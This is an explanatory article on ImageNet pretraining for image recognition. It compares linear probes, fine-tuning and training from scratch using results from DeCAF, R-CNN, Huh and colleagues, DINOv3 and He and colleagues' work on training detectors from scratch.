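# ImageNet pretraining and how well pretrained visual features generalise

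## ImageNet and the ways a trained network is reused

ImageNet pretraining is a way to build image-recognition systems. Engineers train a neural network on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, then reuse the trained network as the starting point for another task, such as finding defects in steel or telling car models apart. The new task often has only a few thousand labelled images, sometimes a few dozen, and pretraining is meant to make up for that shortage. Experiments in the years after 2012 made the practice standard, but researchers still disagree about why it helps. Some think the network learns visual features that suit almost any image, others that the main gain is a shorter training run, and others that the features are useful but need adjusting to each new kind of image.

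### What ImageNet contains

ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges those sets in a hierarchy, with "cow" below "mammal", for example. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, counted 14,197,122 images in 21,841 of these categories, or about 650 each. The project's team found images by entering each category's synonyms into image search engines, in English and in translation. It then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm that each image matched its category. Several workers voted on each image, and harder categories needed more votes, so an image of a Burmese cat might need five while an image of a cat needed far fewer. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong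 labels. Later estimates of the error rate are much higher, at over 6% of the validation images.

"ImageNet" usually means a subset of this collection. For an annual competition that began in 2010, the organisers picked 1,000 categories, none of them a parent of another, and from 2012 they kept the list fixed. This subset, ImageNet-1k, has 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Each image has exactly one label. The classes cover the visual world unevenly. Dog breeds make up 120 of them, whereas Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found only 10 for cars, all broad ones such as "sports car".

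The full collection, usually called ImageNet-21k, is about eleven times larger than ImageNet-1k, but far fewer people pretrain on it. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (Ridnik, Noy and colleagues, 2021) lists several reasons. The dataset's labels overlap, so one photograph of a chair may be labelled "chair" and another "furniture". Some classes hold fewer than ten images and others thousands, there is no official split into training and validation images, and the raw files take up 1.3 terabytes. Ridnik and colleagues dropped every class with fewer than 500 images, which removed about half the classes but only 13% of the images. Both small and large networks pretrained on the remainder did better on later tasks than networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k. Even so, "ImageNet-pretrained" on its own nearly always refers to ImageNet-1k.

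### From pixels to features to class scores

A typical network in this literature is ResNet-50, one of a family of designs that He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Its input is a photograph cropped to 224 × 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer slides 64 small filters across the image. Each filter is a grid of adjustable numbers, called weights. At every position, the layer multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. The output is 64 maps, each showing where one filter responded strongly.

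Later layers apply the same operation to the maps from earlier layers. The maps get smaller and more numerous, going from 256 maps of 56 × 56 values to 512 of 28 × 28, then 1,024 of 14 × 14, and finally 2,048 of 7 × 7. Early filters tend to respond to edges, blobs of colour and simple textures, and later ones to object parts and whole objects. Shortcuts that add a block's input to its output make a network this deep trainable. The network then averages each of the 2,048 final maps to a single number, and these 2,048 numbers are the image's features.

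The output layer, the last in the network, turns features into class scores. For each of the 1,000 classes, it multiplies every feature by a weight, sums the results and adds an offset. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the correct label and shifts every weight in the network slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It repeats this over many passes through the images. The learning rate controls the size of the shifts.

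The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, and top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which that answer matches the label. Two networks with the same design can differ noticeably in top-1 accuracy. The software library PyTorch offers two sets of ResNet-50 weights, both trained on ImageNet-1k, that differ only in the training recipe. Its *resnet50* documentation page lists their top-1 accuracies as 76.13% and 80.858%.

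The pretraining described so far is supervised, meaning that people label every image and the network learns from its errors against those labels. Self-supervised learning needs no labels, because the training task comes from the images themselves. Some methods hide patches of an image and train the network to fill them in. Others give it two altered copies of one photograph, for example cropped and recoloured differently, and train it to produce similar features for both. Without the need for labelling, the training set can grow to web scale. DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025, learned from about 1.7 billion images, more than a thousand times as many as ImageNet-1k contains. Both kinds of pretraining produce weights that turn images into features, and engineers can reuse those weights in the same ways.

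### Three ways to handle a new task

Suppose an engineer wants to adapt a pretrained ResNet-50 to Stanford Cars, a dataset of 8,144 training and 8,041 test photographs in 196 classes, each a particular make, model and year of car. The engineer replaces the output layer for ImageNet's 1,000 classes with a new one that has 196 outputs. The new layer has 2,048 × 196 weights plus 196 offsets, or 401,604 numbers to learn. PyTorch's ResNet-50 has 25,557,032 weights and offsets in total, of which 2,049,000 are in the discarded output layer. The remaining 23,508,032 are pretrained, so the new layer makes up less than 2% of the adapted network. The three approaches differ in what the engineer does with the pretrained 98%.

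In a linear probe, the engineer freezes the pretrained weights, runs each training photograph through the network once, and stores its 2,048 features. A linear classifier then learns to predict the car from those features, so only the 401,604 new weights change. This takes little compute, and Kornblith and colleagues point out that the fitting problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. But a linear classifier can only weigh and add the features it receives. If two car models produce nearly the same 2,048 numbers, no choice of weights will separate them reliably. Researchers therefore use linear probes to measure how much useful information frozen features contain.

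Fine-tuning starts from the same pretrained weights and the same new output layer, but training on the car photographs can change all 23,909,636 weights in the network. The learning rate needs care, because large early steps can destroy what the network learned on ImageNet. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook produced largely with an AI model, uses a rate about 30 times smaller for the pretrained weights than for the new layer. Kornblith and colleagues instead tried a grid of learning rates and chose the best on held-out images. Their fine-tuning runs lasted 20,000 steps of 256 images, or roughly 630 passes through the Stanford Cars training set.

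Training from scratch keeps the ResNet-50 design and throws away the pretrained weights. Every weight starts at a random value, and all 23.9 million have to learn from 8,144 photographs, which is almost 3,000 weights per image. Kornblith and colleagues ran all three procedures on Stanford Cars with a ResNet-50:

| Approach | The 23,508,032 pretrained weights | Weights trained on car photographs | Top-1 accuracy |
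|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Kept unchanged | 401,604 | 59.5% |
| Fine-tuning | Used as the starting point | 23,909,636 | 91.7% |
| From scratch | Replaced by random values | 23,909,636 | 88.5% |

The linear probe does badly on Stanford Cars because ImageNet has only 10 broad car classes, so pretraining did little to train the network to distinguish a 2010 saloon from the 2012 version. The number of car pictures is not the main problem, since ImageNet's training set contains 12,455 of them, more than Stanford Cars itself. On the Oxford-IIIT Pets dataset, which has 37 cat and dog breeds, most of them also ImageNet classes, the same ResNet-50 reached a mean per-class accuracy of 91.5% with a linear probe, 92.5% with fine-tuning and only 78.1% from scratch. Whether a linear probe beats training from scratch can therefore depend on how much the old and new classes overlap.

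The amount of target data also matters. In a teaching example, Birchfield pretrained a very small network on 600 pictures of aeroplanes and cars, then trained it on 15 pictures of cats and 15 of trucks. Averaged over eight runs, accuracy on new pictures was 63.6% when training from scratch, 69.5% with frozen features and 76.7% with fine-tuning. Frozen features from an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, reached 98.1% with the same 30 images. Birchfield notes that this last comparison favours ImageNet, because its classes include cats and several kinds of vehicle.

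People also mix these approaches, for instance by freezing the early layers and fine-tuning the later ones. Outlining objects or drawing boxes around them takes more than one linear layer on top of the pretrained part, called the backbone. The word "frozen" can mislead when researchers report results for these tasks, because they have usually trained a sizeable second network on top of the unchanged backbone. Such results measure the features themselves less directly than a linear probe does.

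### Two meanings of generalising

A useful classifier has to work on photographs it was not trained on, and researchers usually test this on held-out images from the same collection. Saying that pretrained features "generalise beyond the training distribution" is a stronger claim, and people use the phrase for two different situations.

When people say that pretrained features generalise, they often mean that the features transfer to a new task or domain. The source domain is the kind of image the network was pretrained on, typically everyday photographs. The target domain is the kind it will be used on, which might be X-ray images of metal castings. An engineer has at least some target images and can use them to fit a linear probe or fine-tune the network. The relevant measure is how much the pretrained weights help compared with not using them.

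The other situation is distribution shift, where the task stays the same but the images change after training. For example, the 196-class car classifier might learn from sharp daylight photographs and then receive frames from a traffic camera at night. Nobody retrains the model, so the relevant measure is how far its accuracy falls. A score of 91.7% on the Stanford Cars test set is evidence about transfer, but it is very weak evidence about accuracy on the traffic camera frames. Whether fine-tuning or frozen features work better may also change when the images shift.

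### Scores other than accuracy

Top-1 accuracy can hide a great deal when some classes are rare. Birchfield trained a four-class model with few pictures of trucks, and it recognised only 13 of 150 trucks in the test set. Its recall for trucks, the share of real trucks it found, was therefore 9%. Its precision, the share of its "truck" answers that were correct, was 72%. Two common measures build on counts of this kind:

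- Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, traced out as the model accepts less and less confident answers. In object detection, a predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box by more than a set threshold.
- Area under the curve (AUC) usually refers to the curve of recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

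Papers often report AP averaged over classes, as mean average precision, and multiply it by 100.

### Still the default in 2026

ImageNet weights are still in everyday use, even though larger self-supervised models are available. Birchfield calls ImageNet-pretrained backbones "the default starting point in practice". According to the survey *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning* (2026), most systems that assign several labels to one picture also build on them. Convenience must be part of the reason, since the ResNet-50 weights are a free download of under 100 megabytes.

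In *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection*, a study by the tyre maker Michelin and the Université Clermont Auvergne, Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues (2026) tested whether DINOv3 should replace a ResNet-50 with supervised ImageNet weights, which they describe as still a standard recipe in industrial inspection. To keep the network design constant, they used the newer ConvNeXt-T with either supervised ImageNet weights or weights distilled from DINOv3, meaning the small network had learned to imitate a much larger one.

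On aerial photographs of aircraft, DINOv3 weights did better than ImageNet weights after fine-tuning, with a mean AP of 84.5 against 82.9, but ImageNet weights did better when the backbone stayed frozen (72.9 against 70.4). On X-ray images of castings, ImageNet weights did better both after fine-tuning (29.7 against 27.8) and with the backbone frozen (21.3 against 7.9). Gharbage and colleagues ran each configuration with a single random seed, so the gaps of one or two points could be noise. The frozen X-ray gap of more than 13 points is much harder to attribute to chance.

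## The view that features learned on ImageNet are general

Many of the researchers who made ImageNet pretraining standard held that a network trained on ImageNet learns a general description of images that also separates ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They argued roughly that, to sort 1.28 million photographs correctly, a network has to ignore variation within a class, such as lighting or camera angle, and respond to what distinguishes one class from another. Edges, textures, shapes and object parts distinguish classes well, and almost every photograph contains them. On this view, a new task needs only a simple classifier on top of the same features, and a few dozen labelled examples per class can be enough to fit it.

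In 2013 this view led to the prediction that frozen ImageNet features would outperform features experts had designed by hand, even on tasks the network had never been trained on. Researchers could test this easily.

### Frozen features against hand-designed ones

Before 2012, most recognition systems started from hand-designed features. Two of the best known, SIFT and HOG, divide an image into small blocks and measure how strong the edges are in each direction. Engineers combined several such features, often added information about where an object's parts were, and trained a classifier on the result.

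Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, replaced hand-designed features with features from AlexNet, the eight-layer network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. They trained their own copy on ImageNet-1k, froze its weights and fitted linear probes to the activations of one of its last hidden layers.

The cleanest test by Donahue and colleagues used photographs of 200 bird species. An existing system located the birds' parts, described each part with hand-designed features and reached 51.0% accuracy. When they replaced the hand-designed features with AlexNet's, accuracy rose to 65.0%. AlexNet's frozen features reached 58.8% without any part information, above the 56.8% of the best earlier part-based method.

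They also trained a classifier to recognise office objects in product pictures from Amazon, then tested it on webcam pictures of the same kinds of object. It got 11.1% right with SURF, another hand-designed feature, and 52.2% with AlexNet's features. When the training pictures came from a digital SLR camera in an office, the figures were 38.8% and 91.5%.

Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) ran a wider version of the experiment in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, using OverFeat, a similar network trained on ImageNet-1k. They chose tasks progressively further from ImageNet classification and again left the network unchanged. The table combines both groups' results. Scores are accuracies in percent, except in the PASCAL VOC and people rows, which give mean AP.

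| Task | Frozen ImageNet features | Best hand-designed rival | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, 101 categories (Caltech-101) | 86.9 | 84.3 | Donahue and colleagues |
| Scenes, 397 categories (SUN-397) | 40.9 | 38.0 | Donahue and colleagues |
| Objects, 20 categories (PASCAL VOC 2007) | 77.2 | 71.1 | Razavian and colleagues |
| Indoor scenes, 67 categories | 69.0 | 64.0 | Razavian and colleagues |
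| Birds, 200 species | 61.8 | 56.8 | Razavian and colleagues |
| Flowers, 102 categories | 86.8 | 80.7 | Razavian and colleagues |
| Attributes of people, such as "wears a hat" | 73.0 | 69.9 | Razavian and colleagues |

The margins are only 2.6 to 6.1 points, but the rivals were elaborate systems built for their tasks, and one took weeks to train. Razavian and colleagues concluded that deep networks should now be "the primary candidate in essentially any visual recognition task".

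Some details weaken the result. Razavian and colleagues got the scores in the table by adding cropped, rotated and mirrored copies of each image. Without those copies, the frozen features scored lower than the best rival on indoor scenes (58.4 against 64.0), birds (53.3 against 56.8) and flowers (74.7 against 80.7). They also scored lower on some tests of image retrieval, where a system has to find other pictures of the same thing. They scored 68.0 on Oxford buildings, against 81.7 for the best engineered method, and 42.3 against 45.4 on smooth sculptures with little texture.

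Donahue and colleagues also noted that the competing methods on Caltech-101 did not learn from an outside collection of 1.2 million labelled images. In a footnote, they added that an AlexNet with random weights produced features about as good as traditional hand-designed ones. Some of the network's advantage on Caltech-101 may therefore come from its design rather than its training on ImageNet.

### Object detection

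At the 2012 ImageNet workshop, researchers debated whether the new network's success at classification would carry over to object detection, which requires drawing a box around each object. The usual test for detection was PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs covering 20 kinds of object, with far too few labelled images to train a large network.

*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) introduced a detector called R-CNN to answer the question. For each photograph, an existing algorithm proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object. R-CNN stretches each region to a fixed size, passes it through an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet, and gives the resulting features to a separate linear classifier for each object type.

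With the network frozen, R-CNN reached a mean AP of 44.2 to 46.2 on PASCAL VOC 2007, depending on which layer supplied the features. The standard detector built on HOG features reached 33.7. This gap of more than 10 points is much wider than any in the classification table. Girshick and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on PASCAL regions, which raised the score to 54.2. On PASCAL VOC 2010, R-CNN scored 50.2, against 35.1 for a system that used the same region proposals with SIFT-type features. Adding a step that corrects the position of each box raised R-CNN's score to 53.7.

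Fine-tuning added eight points, so the frozen features were not the best possible ones for PASCAL. Girshick and colleagues still read the result as support for generality, because features from the last convolutional layer improved by only 3.1 points, whereas those from the final hidden layer improved by 9.5. They inferred that the convolutional features "are general" and that fine-tuning mostly teaches the later layers to combine them for the new task. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on two numbers and needs direct tests of how well each layer's features transfer.

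### Which parts of ImageNet matter

By 2016 the usual explanation for these successes was that ImageNet is very large and has many classes, some of them hard to tell apart. Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, tested that explanation by removing parts of ImageNet. They pretrained a new AlexNet on each reduced version, then fine-tuned it on three tasks: PASCAL VOC 2007 detection, recognising what people are doing in PASCAL photographs, and classifying the 397 scene types of SUN-397. They averaged the detection results over three runs, with a spread of about 0.1 to 0.3 points where they reported one.

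| What AlexNet was pretrained on | PASCAL detection (mean AP) | SUN-397 scenes (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet-1k, about 1,000 images per class | 58.3 | 52.2 |
| 500 images per class | 57.0 | 49.7 |
| 250 images per class | 54.6 | 46.7 |
| 125 classes with 1,000 images each | 50.6 | 42.2 |
| All images, relabelled with 127 coarse classes | 55.5 | 48.7 |
| 771 classes, with every PASCAL object removed | 57.8 | not tested |
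| Places, a collection of scene photographs | 53.8 | not tested |
| Nothing (random weights) | 41.3 | 35.7 |

Pretraining on all of ImageNet adds 17 points on detection. Half the images give 15.7 of those points, and a quarter give 13.3. (For the quarter, Huh and colleagues report a score of 54.6 in the text but 52.5 in a later table, so the true loss may be somewhat larger.) Scene classification loses more, with a quarter of the images giving only 11 of 16.5 points. It is therefore fair to say that half of ImageNet is nearly as good as the whole, but not that a small sample is enough.

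Fine distinctions between classes matter less than many people had assumed. Huh and colleagues made the 127 coarse classes by merging labels up the WordNet hierarchy, so the network no longer had to separate one dog breed from another. It still kept 14.2 of the 17 points on detection. When the coarse network grouped images by the fine classes, whose labels it had never received, its accuracy was only about 15% below that of a network trained on the fine labels. For action and scene recognition, networks pretrained with 753 or 918 partly merged classes did slightly better than the one pretrained with all 1,000.

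The study's best evidence for generality comes from removing every ImageNet class that matched one of PASCAL's 20 object types. Huh and colleagues pretrained on the 771 classes that remained, and the detection score fell by half a point. A network can evidently learn most of what it needs to detect buses and sheep from photographs of other things. The Places result also supports generality, because a network pretrained on scenes did worse than one pretrained on objects but kept 12.5 of the 17 points gained from ImageNet pretraining.

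An experiment by Huh and colleagues suggests that broader training does not always give more useful features. They split ImageNet into two unrelated halves, one mostly of inanimate objects and the other mostly of living things. For each half, they compared a network pretrained only on that half with a network pretrained on all of ImageNet, after refitting only the last layer of the second network to that half. In both cases, the network pretrained on the half alone did better on it. When they let all layers of the broadly trained network train for much longer, the extra images helped with inanimate objects but still did not help with living things.

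Huh and colleagues acknowledge the main limits of their study. They tested only one network design, AlexNet, which has eight layers with weights, compared with 50 in ResNet-50. A network that cannot make use of more images will make extra images look unnecessary, and Ridnik and colleagues later found that ResNet-era networks did benefit from the much larger ImageNet-21k. PASCAL and SUN also consist of ordinary photographs, so they may be too similar to ImageNet to test generality properly. Every score in the table comes after fine-tuning, so the scores measure how good a starting point the weights are. Huh and colleagues suggested that a stricter test would use little or no fine-tuning.

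The bottom row also calls for some caution, because Huh and colleagues took its two random-weight scores from earlier papers. Every apparent gain from pretraining in the table therefore depends on how well those earlier networks were trained.

### DINOv3 and the move beyond ImageNet

Huh and colleagues thought their results might mean that a much larger dataset would struggle to beat ImageNet. That seemed plausible for a few years but no longer does. People who now argue that pretrained visual features are general usually mean features learned from web-scale datasets, and their main example is Meta's DINOv3.

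Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a network of 6.7 billion weights, about 260 times as many as ResNet-50, without human labels. The network is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small square patches and computes features for each patch and for the whole image. They started with about 17 billion public Instagram images. A program grouped similar images and sampled evenly across the groups so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones, which left 1.689 billion images. They then added images that resembled those in selected reference datasets, along with several public collections. One of these collections, ImageNet-1k, supplies 10% of the training batches on its own.

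In simplified form, the self-supervised training works like this:

1. The program cuts ten crops from each image, two large and eight small, and alters them.
2. It runs two copies of the network, a "student" and a "teacher". Training adjusts only the student, and the teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's.
3. Each copy scores a crop against a long list of learned reference patterns. The student has to produce the same scores for one crop that the teacher produces for another crop of the same image.
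4. The program hides some patches from the student, which has to predict the teacher's output for them.
5. A smaller term pushes the features of different images apart.

In the third step, the student has to predict what the teacher computed from a whole dog when the student sees only, say, an ear and some grass. The task uses no category labels, such as "dog". Siméoni and colleagues argue that the features are therefore not biased towards a particular set of labels, as features from supervised training on ImageNet might be.

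As training went on, the features for whole images kept improving, but after about 200,000 steps the features for individual patches got worse, which made the network worse at outlining objects. The researchers addressed this with Gram anchoring, which uses an earlier version of the network to record how similar each patch in an image is to every other patch, then penalises the current network for departing from that pattern. The features can still change as long as the similarities between them hold. In one comparison, this raised the score for outlining objects with a linear layer from 50.3 to 55.7, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed (88.2% to 88.0%).

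For the headline tests, Siméoni and colleagues froze the network:

- On COCO, a standard detection benchmark of everyday photographs, DINOv3 reached a mean AP of 66.1. The best rival reached 66.0, after its builders had trained about 2 billion weights for the purpose.
- On ADE20k, where a system has to label every pixel, it reached 63.0 with a large trained decoder, level with the best result to that date. The measure is mean intersection over union, the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. With only a linear layer it reached 55.9, against 49.5 for its predecessor DINOv2.
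- On iNaturalist 2021, a large test of plant and animal species, a linear probe reached 89.8%. The best network trained on captioned images reached 87.0%.

The COCO score depends on the detector as well as the frozen features, since the detector on top of them has 100 million trained weights, about four times as many as a ResNet-50.

DINOv3 scores lower on ImageNet classification than the Perception Encoder, a network trained on captioned images, with linear probe accuracies of 88.4% and 89.3%. The Perception Encoder also has the higher average over 12 smaller classification datasets, at 94.5% against 93.0%. DINOv3's clearest advantage is in tasks that depend on where things are in the image.

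The choice of training images also matters a great deal. In shorter training runs, a network trained on the raw Instagram pool reached 70.1% on iNaturalist 2021, and one trained on the final mixture reached 87.0%. Siméoni and colleagues chose part of that mixture to cover subjects that later tasks would need. Some of DINOv3's generality therefore comes from people anticipating the tasks, which makes the results weaker evidence about tasks that nobody anticipated. The Michelin X-rays of castings may be one such task, since frozen weights distilled from DINOv3 did far worse on them than ImageNet weights. Meta itself trained a separate version of DINOv3 for satellite images.

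### Textures, galaxies, aerial scenes and X-rays

Researchers now routinely run the stricter test that Huh and colleagues asked for. They freeze a network pretrained on ImageNet-1k and fit linear probes on its features, using images that look very different from everyday photographs.

Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026), in *VISReg*, proposed a new self-supervised training method and compared it with older ones in this way. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, repeated the probes in November with their own method, PolarReg. The table shows some of the results. DINO is the 2021 ancestor of DINOv3, and the last two rows are networks pretrained on more than ImageNet-1k. The chest X-ray scores are mean AP over 14 findings and the others are accuracies, so the columns are not comparable.

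| Frozen network | Pretraining images | Textures | Galaxies | Aerial scenes | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO (base size) | ImageNet-1k | 74.3 | 72.8 | 91.5 | 24.6 |
| VISReg (base size) | ImageNet-1k | 75.7 | 74.0 | 90.9 | 24.9 |
| VISReg (large) | ImageNet-1k | 76.5 | 76.3 | 90.1 | 23.6 |
| PolarReg (large) | ImageNet-1k | 76.6 | 76.0 | 89.7 | 23.1 |
| VISReg (large) | Full ImageNet, about 14 million | 80.7 | 79.8 | 92.8 | 24.5 |
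| DINOv2 (large) | 142 million, mostly from the web | 82.2 | 76.7 | 94.3 | 23.8 |

A linear classifier can sort galaxies into ten types with about 75% accuracy, and classify aerial photographs with about 90%, using features that a network learned only from ImageNet-1k, without labels. This supports the view that ImageNet features are general, because nobody chose ImageNet's images with galaxies in mind.

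The effect of a larger pretraining set differs between the columns. Scores on textures and aerial scenes improve with more images, and both datasets consist of ordinary colour photographs, though the aerial ones show an unusual viewpoint. Scores on chest X-rays do not improve. DINOv2 learned from more than a hundred times as many images as the base-size VISReg network and scored about a point lower. A network may learn nothing further about X-rays from more everyday photographs, though a linear probe may also be too simple to bring out what the features contain. In an earlier test by Wu and colleagues, the AUC on chest X-rays was about 0.76, which is well above chance but far from reliable.

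Das and Chaudhari also found that their network tends to give shorter output vectors to images unlike its training data. Vector length alone separated ImageNet photographs from galaxies with an AUC of 0.80, from chest X-rays with 0.82 and from retina scans with 0.95. So features can be useful even on images that the network's output marks as unfamiliar.

### Useful compared with what?

The argument for generality is that one fixed set of features works well on many tasks the network was not trained for. Features that captured only ImageNet's classes could not do this, so the features must capture something that images have in common. This is a convincing argument against the idea that networks merely memorise ImageNet's categories, and the 771-class experiment alone would make the argument hard to reject.

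But whether features work well depends on what they are compared with, and that comparison has changed over time. Donahue, Razavian and Girshick compared ImageNet features with hand-designed ones, which almost nobody uses for these tasks now. Huh and colleagues compared them with random weights, and Siméoni and colleagues compared DINOv3 mainly with other large pretrained networks. Someone with a specific task needs to know whether features learned from the target images themselves would work better. They did for recognising car models, where Kornblith and colleagues found that training from scratch easily beat a linear probe on ImageNet features.

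Galaxies make the same point without using labels for the pretraining. Both 2026 papers include small networks that learned only from Galaxy10, a set of about 17,700 galaxy images, with no ImageNet pretraining at all:

| Pretraining | Network size | Use on Galaxy10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISReg on ImageNet-1k | Base | Linear probe | 74.0% |
| VISReg on full ImageNet | Large | Linear probe | 79.8% |
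| VISReg on Galaxy10 only | Small | Linear probe | 80.5% |
| PolarReg on Galaxy10 only | Small | Linear probe | 82.1% |
| VISReg on ImageNet-1k | Base | Fine-tuned | 87.0% |

The small network has about a quarter of the weights of the base-size one and learned from roughly 1% as many images as ImageNet-1k contains, yet its features are better for galaxies. The comparison is not exact, because the small networks received images at a lower resolution and their scores are the best that the probe reached on the test images at any point in training, which inflates the scores slightly. This inflation is probably too small to explain a lead of six to eight points over the base-size network.

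The highest score, in the last row, however, belongs to a network that was pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on galaxies. This suggests that ImageNet features are a good starting point even where they work poorly without further training. But the fine-tuning comparison by Wu and colleagues does not include a base-size network trained from scratch on the labelled galaxies, so we cannot tell how much of the 87.0% is due to ImageNet.

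## The view that pretraining mostly saves training time

*Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) compared object detectors trained with and without pretraining, and let those without it train for as long as they needed. This comparison is missing for galaxies. Pretrained weights brought a detector to its final accuracy sooner but did not raise that accuracy unless target images were scarce. Kaiming He had led the work on ResNet and Girshick the work on R-CNN, so both had helped to make ImageNet pretraining standard.

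People who hold this view accept that networks learn useful features on ImageNet, but argue that a network can learn equally good features from the target images, given enough images and training time. A detector that starts from random weights will also learn to respond to edges and textures, and pretraining only gives it that ability in advance.

### Training a detector from scratch

By 2018 many researchers believed that a detector trained without pretrained weights needed a specially designed network. Kaiming He and colleagues instead used Mask R-CNN, a standard detector that draws a box around each object and outlines it, and kept the settings its developers had tuned for pretrained backbones. They changed only the normalisation and the length of training.

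Normalisation layers keep the values inside a network in a range where training works. The usual kind, batch normalisation, rescales each feature using its mean and spread over all the images that a graphics processor handles at once. Detectors need large images, about 800 pixels on the shorter side, so only two fit on each processor, and statistics from two images are very noisy. Fine-tuning can avoid the problem by keeping the statistics from pretraining fixed, but a network with random weights has no such statistics. He and colleagues therefore used either group normalisation, which computes its statistics within a single image, or a form of batch normalisation that pools them across all eight processors. They used the same layers in the pretrained networks, which made those networks more accurate too.

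Training also had to last longer. Mask R-CNN was usually fine-tuned for 90,000 steps of 16 images (the 1× schedule) or 180,000 steps (2×), and He and colleagues went up to 540,000 steps (6×). They added all the extra steps to the early period at the full learning rate and kept the final periods at reduced rates the same short length, because long training at a low rate often led to overfitting, where a network fits its training images more closely but does worse on new ones.

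The table gives the AP for boxes on COCO, after training on its 118,287 training images:

| Backbone | Starting weights | 2× | 3× | 4× | 5× | 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random | 36.8 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 40.3 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 41.1 |
| ResNet-101 | Random | 38.2 | 41.0 | 41.8 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 41.8 | 42.3 | 42.3 | 41.9 | 42.2 |

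At 2×, the pretrained ResNet-50 is 3.5 points ahead, but it gains less than a point after that, while the network trained from scratch catches up. The final leads of 0.2 and 0.5 points for random weights are small enough to call a tie. A comparison at 2× alone would therefore make pretraining appear to produce better detectors.

Training from scratch also roughly matched pretraining on very different networks. A ResNeXt-152, which needs about four times the computation of a ResNet-101, reached 50.9 from scratch and 50.3 with pretraining. VGG-16, an older design that needs no normalisation layers, reached 35.2 from scratch and 35.6 with pretraining, both after extremely long runs.

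Training from random weights did slightly better than pretraining where exact position mattered. When He and colleagues counted only boxes that overlapped the true box by at least 75%, training from scratch was ahead by 1.0 point for ResNet-50 and 0.8 for ResNet-101. For locating people's joints, it matched pretraining by the 2× schedule, scoring 65.6 against 65.5. They suggested that a network learns little about position from ImageNet's labels, which name an object without marking where it is.

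### Is the longer schedule fair?

Giving one network three times as many steps looks like favouritism. He and colleagues replied that the pretrained network had already trained on ImageNet, and that a fair comparison has to include that training. They compared 24 passes over COCO after 100 passes over ImageNet with 72 passes over COCO from scratch. ImageNet images count as one object each and 224 × 224 pixels, and COCO images as about seven objects and 800 × 1333 pixels. Multiplying this out gives roughly these totals:

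| What is counted | Pretraining plus fine-tuning | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 131 million | 8.5 million |
| Labelled objects | 148 million | 60 million |
| Pixels | 9.5 trillion | 9.1 trillion |

The network trained from scratch has seen far fewer images and objects than the pretrained one, but about as many pixels, and the pixel count is probably the best guide to the amount of computation. Kaiming He and colleagues suggested that a detector needs a certain total amount of training, and that ImageNet can supply part of it.

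This accounting settles whether ImageNet gives a detector something that COCO cannot. It matters less to an engineer who downloads the weights, because somebody else has already run the 100 passes over ImageNet. That engineer compares 180,000 steps of fine-tuning with 540,000 steps of training from scratch.

### Where the result breaks down

He and colleagues then cut the training set. With 35,000 COCO images, even the pretrained detector overfit under the standard settings. They searched for settings that suited the pretrained detector and used the same ones to train from scratch, which favoured pretraining in the comparison. They repeated the search for each smaller set.

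| Training images | ImageNet weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| COCO, 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| COCO, 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| COCO, 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |
| PASCAL VOC, about 15,000 | 82.7 | 77.6 |

With 10,000 images, training from scratch still matches fine-tuning, although it took 220,000 steps and fine-tuning took 60,000. Training from scratch stops working well somewhere between 10,000 and 3,500 images. With 1,000 images, He and colleagues also searched for settings that suited random weights, which raised the score from 3.5 to 5.4, still far below the 9.9 from fine-tuning.

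PASCAL VOC has more images than the 10,000-image COCO set, but a pretrained detector still scored 5.1 points higher on it than one trained from scratch for eight times as many steps. PASCAL scores run higher than COCO scores because the benchmark accepts looser boxes. PASCAL images contain about 2.3 labelled objects each, so 15,000 of them contain about 35,000 objects, while 10,000 COCO images contain about 70,000. PASCAL also has only 20 classes, compared with COCO's 80. He and colleagues suspected that having few objects and classes hurts in the same way as having few images.

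The PASCAL gap is much smaller than the 17 points that Huh and colleagues had attributed to ImageNet. The two experiments used different networks and training images, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but some of the 17 points probably arose because people then trained networks from scratch poorly.

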